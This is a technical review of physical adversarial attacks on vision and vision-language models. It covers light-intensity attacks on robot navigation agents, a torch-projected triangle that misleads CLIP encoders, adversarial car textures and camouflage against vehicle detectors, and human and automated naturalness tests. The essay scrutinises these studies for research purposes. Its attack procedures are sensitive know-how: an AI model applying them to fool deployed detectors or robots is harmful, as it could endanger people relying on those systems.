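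### One light in a simulated house

In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025; presented at CVPR 2026) attack navigation agents, which steer a robot through a house using camera images and a written instruction. The two they attacked, SPOC and FLaRe, had to find an object, fetch one, or visit every room of a house simulated in AI2-THOR.

The attack controls one light for the whole house and changes only its intensity, between 0 (off) and 1.5. In the static version, the attack finds an intensity by trial and error and keeps it fixed throughout a task.

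1. Run the agent with the light 0.05 brighter, and again with it 0.05 darker.
2. If the agent fails the task in either run, stop and keep that intensity.
3. Otherwise score both routes and move 0.05 towards the intensity with the higher score. Occasionally move the other way, to avoid getting stuck.

The score adds up the agent's distance from the goal G at each step t of a route with T steps, and gives later steps more weight:

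$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\,\lVert p_t - G\rVert$$

Here p_t is the agent's position. Li and colleagues weight late steps more because an agent can often correct an early detour.

The dynamic version switches the light between the intensity found this way and complete darkness. Before each step, it computes the agent's next move with and without switching the light, and switches if that would turn the agent further from the straight line to the goal. This is a rough guide, since the right way out of a room often leads away from the goal at first.

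The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed in normal light but failed under each attack.

| Agent and task | Random steady light | Searched steady light | Searched light with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.2% | 60.4% | 96.2% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit all rooms | 23.8% | 52.4% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.2% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
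| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.3% | 68.8% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, visit all rooms | 15.1% | 57.5% | 74.8% |

A comparison attack that repainted the walls caused fewer failures than the searched steady light in every row.

### How much of the failure comes from the light

The random baseline tries one intensity per task, while the search may run the agent many times and stops at the first failure. This difference matters more for a robot than for a photograph, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. The published percentages suggest that its results vary even in normal light. For SPOC's object search, 23.23% fits 23 failures out of 99 completed tasks, and 60.38% fits 64 out of 106. These percentages can't come from the same number of completed tasks, although both tests used the same 200 tasks.

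An agent that fails 5% of its runs even in unchanged light has a 64% chance of failing at least once in twenty runs. Running the agent in normal light as many times as the search does would show how many failures come from repetition alone, but Li and colleagues report no such control.

In tests at 21 steady light intensities between 0 and 2, SPOC's success rate at object search rose and fell irregularly, with a gap of nearly ten percentage points between the best and worst settings. So no single intensity comes close to causing the 60% failure rate. Most of those failures appear only when the attack's search picks a different intensity, or just a different run, for each task.

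### The cost of ordinary switching

A household lamp stays at one brightness for hours, or someone turns it off once. Li and colleagues limited the number of switches per task, which shows how much effectiveness the attack loses when the light changes as rarely as it would in a home.

| Agent and task | No switches | One | Three | Unlimited | Unlimited number, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
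| SPOC, find an object | 60.4% | 63.2% | 65.1% | 96.2% | 85.9% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 47.3% | 48.5% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 68.8% | 84.4% | 89.9% | 93.6% | 74.3% |

The last column shows an attack that switches the light as often as the unlimited attack, but at random moments. For SPOC, most of the gain comes from frequent switching, whatever its timing. When FLaRe fetches an object, timing matters far more, and one well-timed switch does more harm than many random ones. A plausible attack with a single switch can therefore be strong, but reaching 96% requires a light that keeps switching, which would look like an electrical fault.

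Narrowing the range of light intensities weakens the attack less. With a maximum of 1.0 instead of 1.5, the static attack on SPOC's object search still succeeded on 57.6% of tasks. However, both ranges include darkness, in which a person would also struggle to find a cup. Li and colleagues do not report how often the attack made the house very dark, or how natural the lit rooms looked. Setting a minimum intensity at which people can still find the object would exclude the very dark houses.

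### A coloured triangle from a torch

Li and colleagues change the light across the whole scene. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, 2026) instead shine a small coloured triangle into it. In their attack, MSLA, nine numbers define the triangle: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the corners, which lie on a circle.

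The circle's radius may not exceed a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of the picture. The triangle's opacity is fixed at 50%. These limits are the only plausibility constraints. Zhao and colleagues chose them after testing larger and more opaque triangles, which misled the models more often. They judged that a radius limit of three tenths of the shorter side made the triangle look like a broad patch covering the scene.

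MSLA uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 50 triangles, recombines the better ones and makes random changes, for up to 200 generations. It minimises

$$\log(p_t+\epsilon) - H(p)$$

where p_t is the probability of the true label and ε is a small constant. H is the entropy of the model's answers, so the second term rewards uncertainty about the label. It doesn't reward a variety of triangles, as ViewFool's entropy term does for camera positions, and the search stops at the first success.

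The test used the same 300 photographs and four encoders as Liu and colleagues' lighting attack. The table shows how many photographs each encoder labelled correctly.

| Encoder | Unaltered | Three searched lamps | Searched triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 11% |

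The triangle is clearly stronger, but its search may try 10,000 pictures per photograph, compared with 4,000 for the lamps. Zhao and colleagues also give no results for random triangles, so the search's contribution is unknown. They otherwise follow Liu and colleagues' protocol but leave out its naturalness scores, so the comparison covers only attack strength. A hard-edged pink triangle on a teddy bear could well score lower on naturalness than the lamps.

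When the objective was the plain probability p_t instead of the full formula, OpenCLIP's accuracy was 44%. With what appears to be the log term alone, it was 31%. The two versions should perform about equally well, because the logarithm ranks any two triangles in the same order as the probability does, and this genetic algorithm uses only that order to select parents. Either the versions differed in some other way or results vary greatly between runs. In both cases, the further gain of 2 to 5 points from the entropy term is uncertain.

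Zhao and colleagues then tested the pictures on the same six larger models that Liu and colleagues had used. Question-answering scores fell by 38 to 57 points, and caption scores by 16 to 28. LLaVA-1.5's question-answering score, for instance, fell from 68% to 24%. A small triangle leaves most of the scene unchanged, so the reference answers are more likely to remain valid than after a full relighting, unless the triangle covers the relevant object. All ten models date from early 2024 or earlier, at least two years before the paper appeared.

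### From the picture to the torch

The digital triangle is not always physically feasible, because real light can only add to what is already there, while a half-opaque patch can also darken. If the program uses ordinary blending, a black triangle lowers a white wall's brightness from 200 to 100, which no torch can do. A blue triangle likewise removes half of the wall's red and green.

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues put a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a torch. They measured the sheet's colour through the camera and used it as the starting point for a search on frames from a video of the unlit object. They then cut out the resulting triangle and filmed the object for five to seven seconds with the light on it.

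The projected triangle misled models. In one case, a model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink. However, Zhao and colleagues give success rates only for selected videos, with no overall rate for all the objects they tried. AdvDreamer had already tested a vision-language model on filmed poses of real objects, and it reported results for all 12 objects.

In the selected videos, attacks on EVA-CLIP had one of the higher success rates and attacks on OpenAI's CLIP had a lower one, even though EVA-CLIP was the most resistant encoder on edited photographs and OpenAI's CLIP was the weakest. A few videos cannot establish a new ranking, but they are a reason to doubt that the digital results carry over to physical scenes. Filming each object under an arbitrary triangle would show whether the chosen shape and position matter or whether any bright patch would work.

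### Simulators without gradients

An attacker can tune one light intensity or nine triangle settings by trial and error. But a painted pattern has thousands of separate colours, so tuning it usually requires gradients, which the most realistic simulators don't provide.

Phute and colleagues' software, UNDREAM, therefore pairs the Unreal engine with Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer. Before the attack, UNDREAM copies the scene into Mitsuba for every frame, matching the positions of the camera and the painted object. Each round of the attack then has four steps.

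1. The Unreal engine renders the object with its current texture, including the weather, shadows and surroundings.
2. The target model processes these pictures, and the attack computes how the loss depends on each pixel.
3. Mitsuba converts these pixel gradients into changes to the texture.
4. UNDREAM puts the new texture back on the object in Unreal.

In effect, the attack replaces one factor in the chain rule:

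$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} \approx \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}\right|_{\text{Unreal}} \left.\frac{\partial x'}{\partial T}\right|_{\text{Mitsuba}}$$

T is the texture and x′ is the picture. The loss is exact for the Unreal picture, but the update direction is approximate. If fog in Unreal halves the contrast, the gradient from Mitsuba is twice as large as it should be but has the right sign. If a pedestrian hides part of the object in Unreal but is missing from the Mitsuba copy, the update for the hidden part is meaningless.

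With no limit on the colours, the attack lowered the accuracy of DETR, an object detection network, from 100% to 9.5% on UNDREAM's sample scenes. When each colour value could change by at most 50 levels out of 255, accuracy fell to 33%. The limited attack still caused about three-quarters of the original drop, but a change of 50 levels is easy to see on a plain surface.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, had used the same principle with a much stricter limit. They observe that physical attacks often drop the limit on pixel changes so that the pattern survives printing and photography, which leads to obvious or strange designs. Their attack prints each picture, photographs it and computes the loss from the photograph. It then calculates the gradient as if the printer and camera had changed nothing.

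The classifier ResNet-50 recognised five of six unaltered printouts. With a limit of 4 levels out of 255, ordinary digital noise still left three correct after printing, while noise made with this method left none. Six pictures are a small test, but a larger one in CARLA, a driving simulator, points the same way. There, a patch without limits lowered a detector's average precision from 43.3% to 0%, and a patch limited to 8 levels lowered it to 4.2%. (Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.)

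Making the patch inconspicuous therefore reduced the attack's performance by about 4 points. Feasible attacks can be inconspicuous, although the claim that this one is "imperceptible" is based on the pixel limit, not on a test with viewers.

### Separating paint from light

UNDREAM changes only the parts of an object that the camera sees. In Phute and colleagues' example, a sphere gains a pattern on only one side. But a car on a road needs a pattern that works from all sides and in any light. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to make such a pattern using a 3D reconstruction that they can relight.

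Lou and colleagues start from photographs of a car and fit many small, soft-edged coloured blobs to them, a method called 3D Gaussian splatting. It renders much faster than ViewFool's neural radiance field and also supplies gradients. In the standard method, however, each blob's colour depends on the viewing direction and includes the effect of the original scene's lighting. An attack on these colours could make a door look red from the left and green from the right, which ordinary paint cannot do. Lou and colleagues found this problem in their earlier attack, PGA.

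R-PGA instead gives each blob four material properties. Albedo is the surface colour itself, the share of red, green and blue light that the surface reflects. Roughness determines whether reflections are sharp or blurred, and a metallic value sets how much the surface reflects like metal. The normal is the direction in which the surface faces. The light that reaches the camera is then

$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_\Omega f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

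L_i is the light arriving from direction ω_i, n is the surface normal, and f_r describes how the material reflects that light towards the viewing direction ω_o. For a perfectly matt surface, f_r is the albedo divided by π. If its red albedo is 0.6, the surface reflects 60% of the red light that falls on it, under any lighting and from any direction.

The attack changes only the albedo, which printed stickers can reproduce. It leaves roughness and lighting unchanged because varying the roughness would require a different finish at every point, and the attacker doesn't control the sun. Each point has a single albedo, so the search cannot use different patterns for different views, though glossy highlights may still move with the camera, as they would on a real car. A mask also restricts the changes to areas the team marked beforehand, for instance with red stickers.

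The background must also match the new light. Reconstructing materials for the whole scene failed because few photographs covered its edges, so Lou and colleagues redraw the background with an image translation model trained on CARLA pictures in different weather. The physical formula still controls the car's appearance.

### Practising on the hardest views

A pattern with fixed colours can still work from only a few angles. The usual method averages the loss over random conditions, so success from easy angles can make up for failure from difficult ones. R-PGA instead divides the camera angles, distances and lighting conditions into bins and gives each bin a difficulty score s. After each use, the new score is the mean of the old score and the detector's current loss, which is high when it still finds the car. The chance of drawing bin i next is

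$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

with τ = 1. Every bin starts at 10. If the first visit to a bin gives a loss of 0.5, its score falls to 5.25, and an unvisited bin becomes about 115 times as likely. The attack therefore tries all the bins early on, then returns more often to the hard ones.

That later preference may be mild. If the loss is the detector's confidence in a single picture, it lies between 0 and 1, so the hardest bin is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the easiest once the starting scores have a negligible effect.

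Lou and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the worst case. Sampling in this way, they show, follows the gradient of a smooth function J that satisfies

$$\max_i L_i \le J \le \max_i L_i + \tau\log M$$

for M bins. The proof uses current losses, while the program uses averages of past ones. More importantly, the bound is loose. With τ = 1 and a hypothetical 1,000 bins, J is 6.9 even when the detector misses the car in every bin. A low J therefore guarantees nothing about the worst view when the loss cannot exceed 1. At τ = 0.05 the gap would be only 0.35, but the search would concentrate on very few bins.

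### What each part adds

The digital test covers six kinds of weather, four distances, ten camera heights and 18 directions. The team made the pattern to fool the detector YOLOv3 and also tested it on five others. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, where a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Version | YOLOv3 | Average of six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unpainted car | 0.525 | 0.613 |
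| Full R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Without separate paint and light | 0.082 | 0.126 |
| Without redrawn backgrounds | 0.068 | 0.107 |
| Without extra practice on hard bins | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Separating paint from light matters most, since removing it nearly doubles precision. But that row of the ablation drops both the rule that a point has the same colour from all sides and the training under different lights, so it can't show which of them helped. The ablation also gives only averages, although the difficulty scores are meant to improve results on the worst views. The lowest row would be more informative if it included precision in the hardest conditions.

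The pattern transferred poorly to two larger detectors. DINO's precision fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67, so both still found the car in most pictures. These figures do not support Lou and colleagues' description of the result as "effectively compromising even the most advanced large-scale vision systems".

R-PGA's physical test used printed stickers on a 1:24-scale toy Audi, with about 1,200 pictures of each pattern. R-PGA lowered YOLOv3's precision from 0.91 to 0.28. ACTIVE, the best rival in the published table, lowered it to 0.33, so R-PGA's lead is 0.04, not the 0.06 the paper calculates from a weaker rival.

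| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

R-PGA is stronger than ACTIVE in every light, but it is no steadier across lighting conditions. The gap between its results in the best and worst lighting is 0.18, compared with 0.15 for ACTIVE. The team did not test a random pattern of equally busy stickers, which might also have hidden the toy from the detector some of the time.

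### Consistent paint that anyone can see

R-PGA's loss contains only the detector's confidence, so it doesn't keep the new colours close to the car's original ones or to those of other cars. If the search finds that purple blotches work best, the relightable model renders them consistently at noon, in fog and from behind. The physical constraint prevents impossible surfaces, but a possible one may still look strange to a bystander.

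Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, train an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs, and add several penalties to the attack loss to make the changes inconspicuous. A structure penalty keeps the lightness of each part of the vehicle near its original value, so that doors and windows remain visible. A style penalty matches the vehicle's average visual features to those of a reference area, and another term limits colour changes during the attack stage.

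The reference area can be the vehicle's immediate surroundings, but a car's paint would then have to change as it moved from street to street. It can also be something typical of the whole scene, such as blue sky for an aeroplane. Fang and colleagues report that average precision fell by more than 38% and that people found the results stealthier than those of earlier methods.

This approach gives up the consistency between views that R-PGA was built to provide. The generator repaints one photograph at a time, and no term requires two views of the same car to show the same paint. Anyone painting a real car would have to combine the pictures into one design and test it again from all sides. A car that matches the road may also be hard for people to see. If so, a detector that misses it has failed at a task that people find difficult too, so the test would need to measure how quickly drivers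 notice the car.

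## Testing naturalness against human viewers and real photographs

Fang and colleagues tested their vehicle camouflage on people, which few researchers who design attacks do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty of the papers emphasized that their attack looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those contained no experiment to support the claim. Only five included a test with people, and the tests differed widely.

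"Natural" can mean that a picture looks real, that it matches the original photograph, or that its light obeys physics. A picture can meet some of these criteria but not others.

| Picture | Looks real? | Matches the original? | Obeys physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noon photograph relit as dusk, with one shadow pointing the wrong way | To most viewers | No | No |
| The noon photograph with a small, ugly seam | No | Almost | No |
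| A new photograph of the same scene under a purple lamp | Perhaps not | No | Yes |

LPIPS measures only how closely an image matches the original. Viewers can judge whether a picture looks real, but they often miss a wrong shadow. Checking the physics properly requires a photograph of the same scene under the new light.

### Rating attacked cars in a simulator

Li and colleagues' Physical Attack Naturalness dataset (PAN) contains 2,688 pictures of vehicles from the driving simulator CARLA. Each vehicle carries a pattern from one of five published attacks, ordinary decorative paint, or no pattern. Each of the seven versions appears against two backgrounds, at two light levels, from eight vertical and four horizontal camera angles, and at three distances.

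The team recruited 126 people on a university campus, with an average age of 22. Participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated its naturalness on a five-point scale. Each person rated 320 pictures, giving 15 ratings per picture, of which at least ten remained after quality checks. If the ratings for a picture have a standard deviation of about one point, an average of ten has a standard error of 0.32. That is too imprecise to rank two individual pictures, but each version of the car has 384 pictures, so the averages for whole attacks are much more precise.

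Cars without a pattern scored 3.93 for naturalness, about a point below the maximum. The most natural attack, MeshAdv, scored 2.77. The other four scored lower, including two that their designers had presented as more natural than earlier attacks.

### Conditions that changed the ratings

Light, distance and both camera angles affected the ratings, while the background made no significant difference. Pictures looked more natural in brighter light, from farther away and with the camera level with the car. Li and colleagues report that changing such conditions alone improved naturalness by up to 35%, which would raise a score of 2.0 to 2.7. Some of this improvement may be unrelated to the attacks, since a clean simulated car may also look better from a distance. Comparing attacked and clean cars in the same view would be a better measure.

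The viewing conditions also changed which attack looked more natural. UPC scored higher than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam scored higher at 10 metres and from some angles. A comparison from a single viewpoint can therefore favour either attack. Li and colleagues recommend reporting ratings under several conditions.

Three of the attacks hide their pattern in an ordinary image, such as a bird or a smiling face. Replacing that image with a cat, which participants found the most natural, raised the attacks' naturalness scores by 5 to 8%. Since none of these attacks scored above 2.77, the gain was at most 0.22 points, less than a fifth of the gap to a clean car's score.

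People also gave lower ratings when their gaze stayed on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest designing patterns that draw the gaze away from it, but this would help only if looking at the car causes the low rating. More likely, a strange pattern both attracts attention and looks unnatural. DAS, one of the five attacks, was meant to escape human attention, but the team found no distinctive gaze behaviour for it.

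### How well image metrics agreed with people

Li and colleagues compared the ratings with several automatic measures. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure ranks the pictures in the same order as people do, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The last column is for 504 real photographs that the team took and had people rate the same way.

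| Measure | Simulated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (pixel error) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| E-LPIPS | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| RankIQA, trained on PAN | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| HyperIQA, trained on PAN | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA, trained on PAN | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The first four measures need an original for comparison. LPIPS did much worse than SSIM here, although Laidlaw and colleagues had found that LPIPS matched human judgments well on digital changes. Li and colleagues advise against using either as an indicator of naturalness for physical attacks, but consider SSIM the better fallback.

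The negative values on real photographs are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues note that an exact reference is hard to obtain outside a simulator. If the clean and attacked photographs differ slightly in camera position or light, LPIPS measures those differences along with the pattern.

RankIQA and HyperIQA are networks that score a picture without comparing it to an original. Before training on PAN, their scores hardly agreed with people's, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.16. Training greatly improved agreement on simulated pictures but helped much less on real ones, where RankIQA did not improve at all. The networks probably learned more about how these attacks look in CARLA than about what makes a car look natural.

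### A predictor trained on ratings and gaze

DPA (Dual Prior Alignment) is Li and colleagues' own predictor. A standard image network turns the picture x into a vector f(x), and DPA compares it with five learned vectors z₁ to z₅, one for each possible rating. The cosine similarities become probabilities, and the predicted score is their average rating:

$$p_\ell = \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x), z_\ell))}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp(\cos(f(x), z_j))}, \qquad \hat y = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\,p_\ell$$

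Training combines three losses. The first compares ŷ with the average human rating. The second compares the five probabilities with the spread of individual ratings, so DPA also learns when people disagree. The third compares the image areas that most affect the prediction with the areas where people looked, which discourages DPA from relying on background details.

Because this formula has no temperature and a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, the predicted score can only range from about 1.9 to 4.1. This need not affect the ranking of pictures, but it prevents DPA from giving a very poor picture the low score it deserves.

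Li and colleagues report that DPA beat the best existing measure, SSIM, by 64%, but SSIM had no training on the ratings. DPA's lead over HyperIQA, which had the same training, was 0.025, or about 3%. Without the two extra losses, the correlation was 0.69, and adding either one alone raised it to about 0.71.

DPA would be a weak naturalness penalty because its correlation on real photographs is only 0.43. A search could exploit its mistakes, just as it could exploit those of AdvDreamer's reward model.

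### Asking whether someone edited the picture

PAN covers only cars in one simulator. *SCOOTER*, a protocol for online studies, used ordinary ImageNet photographs and asked people to rate how sure they were that a picture was real or modified, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, and completed six attention checks.

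Participants saw a random selection and usually did not see both versions of the same photograph. Their ratings therefore measure whether a picture looks real, not whether it matches the original. The instructions described typical signs of editing, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers, so participants were probably more suspicious than people who see a picture in daily life.

An earlier outline by Fazlija and colleagues planned for 690 people per attack. The final study used 346 people for six attacks, with 50 to 74 for each. To justify using as few as 50, the team drew millions of random groups of that size from the participants in the first three experiments and found that the average rating hardly varied. However, two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share about 41 members, so their averages vary less than those of independent groups would. Correcting for this overlap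 roughly doubles the variation in the average rating of real photographs, to a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is still small compared with the differences the study found.

### How to show that two ratings are the same

If an ordinary significance test finds no evidence of a difference between attacked pictures and real ones, the pictures may look alike, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference. A claim that they are indistinguishable needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the difference is too large to ignore, rather than that there is none.

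The *SCOOTER* team treats a difference of up to 0.2 rating points as negligible. Let d be the average rating of real photographs minus that of attacked ones, and s its standard error. The method, known as two one-sided tests, checks that d is clearly above −0.2 and clearly below +0.2. With large samples, both of these values must exceed 1.645:

$$z_{-} = \frac{d+0.2}{s}, \qquad z_{+} = \frac{0.2-d}{s}$$

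Three hypothetical studies show how the results can differ from those of an ordinary test, in which a d/s above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a difference.

| Study | d | s | d/s | z₋ | z₊ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few viewers | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Undecided |
| Many viewers, small gap | 0.08 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.3 | 4.0 | Equivalent |
| Many viewers, large gap | 0.50 | 0.03 | 16.7 | 23.3 | −10.0 | Different |

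In the study with few viewers, the ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.03 to 0.63. The attack could therefore be obvious, and it would be careless to call it imperceptible. In the study with many viewers and a small gap, the ordinary test finds a difference, but the equivalence test shows that it is negligible. The study with few viewers and the one with a large gap both fail the equivalence test, so failing it does not prove that people can see a difference. Interpreting a failure also requires the size of the gap and its uncertainty.

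The margin of 0.2 is open to question because it reflects chance variation rather than the smallest difference that matters to a viewer. The team based it on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between its random groups.

### People noticed all six attacks

The table gives the average ratings by people and by GPT-4o, which received nearly the same instructions. Success is the share of photographs on which the attack fooled the classifier. The first three attacks change colours, and the others use diffusion models.

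| Attack | Success | People: real | People: attacked | Gap | GPT-4o: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| NCF | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | −0.63 |

All six failed the equivalence test, which *SCOOTER* takes as evidence that people can tell the pictures apart. The size of the gaps shows this, since even the smallest is more than five times the margin, but the failures alone would not.

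The stronger attacks tended to look less real, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between success and the size of the gap. The team nevertheless concludes that attack strength and human ratings are unrelated. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off, but the figures are what one would expect if there were one. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, had a gap of 1.01 and fooled the classifier on only 4% of the photographs.

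Real photographs scored 1.03 when shown with NCF's garish colours but 0.59 when shown with AdvPP's subtler changes. Participants presumably became less sure about all the images when the edits were hard to see. An attack's rating should therefore be compared with the rating of real photographs from the same session, because the average for real photographs moved by 0.44, more than twice the margin.

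ACA's results illustrate the difference between looking real and matching the original. According to the team, ACA produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the photograph. Yet its gap was slightly smaller than the hue shift's, even though the hue shift leaves every shape in place.

These results don't apply directly to rendering-based attacks, because none of the six attacks relights a scene, moves an object or adds weather. The classifier had also been trained against pixel noise, so the attacks probably needed larger changes than a standard classifier would require.

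### GPT-4o missed the subtlest edits

GPT-4o recognised 96% of the real photographs as real. It also identified about nine in ten pictures from the colour attacks and DiffAttack as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Its average score for AdvPP was on the "real" side of the scale, while people put the same pictures on the "modified" side.

A low score from GPT-4o is therefore better evidence than a high one. Its low scores for Liu and colleagues' relit pictures probably reflect faults that people would also notice, but high scores would not have shown that the pictures could pass as photographs. GPT-4o is attractive because it is cheaper than a study with people. The team estimates that rating a full set of pictures costs $5 with GPT-4o and about $290 with people.

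Standard image metrics did no better. For each attack, the team checked how well 15 metrics that compare a picture with its original, including LPIPS, matched people's ratings of individual pictures. TOPIQ, the best overall, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for the hue shift but below 0.14 for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

The team also used the Fréchet distance, which compares the features of a set of attacked pictures with those of real ones. By this measure, NCF was by far the closest to real photographs, although people found it the least convincing attack. The team presents this as the metric's failure to match human perception, but the size of the sets may explain much of it. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets. Each set contained only the successful attacks, so NCF had more than 2,700 pictures, while AdvPP, which had the worst distance, had 241. Comparing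 equal numbers of pictures would show how much of the ranking remains.

### Switching on a lamp in a real room

Neither study with people could show whether the light in a picture was correct. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) checked this against real photographs. They placed a floor lamp with a round bulb in many indoor scenes and photographed each scene with the lamp off and on, which gave 1,000 pairs. They then gave six image editing models one picture from each pair and an instruction to switch the lamp on or off.

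A direct comparison of pixels would penalise harmless choices, such as a slightly dimmer bulb or a different exposure. The team therefore divides the lit picture by the unlit one, pixel by pixel. Suppose two points on a wall both have a brightness of 0.2, and the lamp adds 0.4 to the nearer one and 0.1 to the other. The ratios are 3 and 1.5. If the model's lamp is only half as bright, they become 2 and 1.25, which is what one gets by halving each correct ratio and adding 0.5. Any change in the lamp's strength or in the exposure has this form, a multiplication and an addition that are the same at every pixel. The team removes both by standardising the ratios E:

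$$S(E) = \frac{E-\mathrm{median}(E)}{\mathrm{MAD}(E)}, \qquad \mathrm{SIE} = \mathrm{mean}\,\big|S(E_{\text{real}})-S(E_{\text{model}})\big|$$

MAD is the median distance between the ratios and their median. The result, the standardised intensity error (SIE), measures whether light fell in the right places. A second score, the low-frequency error (LFE), excludes sharp edges and compares how gradually the light fades across surfaces.

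The next table gives each model's SIE, where lower is better. The last two columns come from a separate test and show how often each of two vision-language models picked a real photograph over an edited one when asked which had more realistic lighting.

| Editing model | SIE, switching on | SIE, switching off | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.81 | 0.77 | 66% | 49% |
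| Nano Banana 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 76% | 66% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.24 | 0.98 | 65% | 73% |
| Flux 2 Max | 1.57 | 1.30 | 25% | 28% |
| Flux 2 Dev | 1.75 | 2.14 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.34 | 1.89 | 66% | 68% |

Küchler and colleagues consider the best models remarkably consistent with real physics, though still imperfect. The table leaves out the worst fifth of each model's results, to exclude cases where the model misunderstood the task. When all pictures are included, Nano Banana Pro's error for switching on rises from 0.81 to 1.25.

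Both judges usually preferred Flux 2 Max's edits to real photographs, although three other models produced more accurate light. Both judges are two years newer than GPT-4o, so age alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's difficulty with convincing fakes.

People did somewhat better. In 970 comparisons between two edited pictures, 19 participants chose the one with the lower SIE about 70% of the time, and around 80% of the time when the scores were far apart. Physically accurate lighting therefore looks better to people, but they often miss even large errors.

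### More errors where the lamp's light is weak

The team divided each scene into six bands by how much light the lamp added. In the brightest band, the lamp added at least 16% of the maximum. If light fell off only with the square of the distance, that band would reach 2.5 times as far from the lamp as the brightest point. When switching the lamp on, every model had an SIE that rose steadily from the brightest band to the dimmest.

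Küchler and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as light travels farther. A spot near the bulb receives most of its light directly, while a distant corner may get much of its light reflected off walls, furniture and the ceiling. A model has to account for all those surfaces to light the corner correctly.

The measurement may also contribute to the trend, because the team calculated the scores separately for each band. If the ratios in a dim band are nearly equal, their MAD is small, and dividing by it magnifies any noise in the edited picture. The LFE was also lowest in the brightest band but stayed roughly constant across the others. The trend is clear, but it does not prove that the models represent distant light less well.

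### When an unedited picture gets the best LPIPS score

In the same study, Küchler and colleagues compared their scores with LPIPS, using the photograph of the lit room as the reference. Nano Banana Pro's edits had an average LPIPS distance of 0.126, the lowest of the six models, but the original picture with the lamp still off scored 0.077. The unedited picture scored better because a few misplaced details increased the distance more than the missing change of light did. The SIE of the unedited picture was 39.9, compared with 0.81 for Nano Banana Pro.

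LPIPS was also sensitive to changes unrelated to the lamp. When the team gave the real photographs a warmer white balance, Nano Banana Pro's LPIPS distance rose from 0.126 to 0.205, while its SIE stayed the same.

In a relighting attack the reference is the original photograph, so an LPIPS penalty likewise favours settings that the relighting model ignores.

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker could also search for changes that it scores as smaller than they look. E-LPIPS is meant to resist this by applying random transformations to the pictures before comparing them. On Li and colleagues' simulated cars, its scores matched human judgments much better than LPIPS scores did. Li and colleagues suspect that patterns designed to mislead one network also disturb the features that other networks use. This would explain why LPIPS did poorly on the simulated cars, but those attacks did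 not target LPIPS, and E-LPIPS also failed on the real photographs.

### What the lamp test means for relighting attacks

Küchler and colleagues did not test any attack or run a classifier on their pictures. They also excluded IC-Light, the model used in both LightD and the attack by Liu and colleagues, because it could not perform their task. Their error figures are therefore not direct evidence about either attack.

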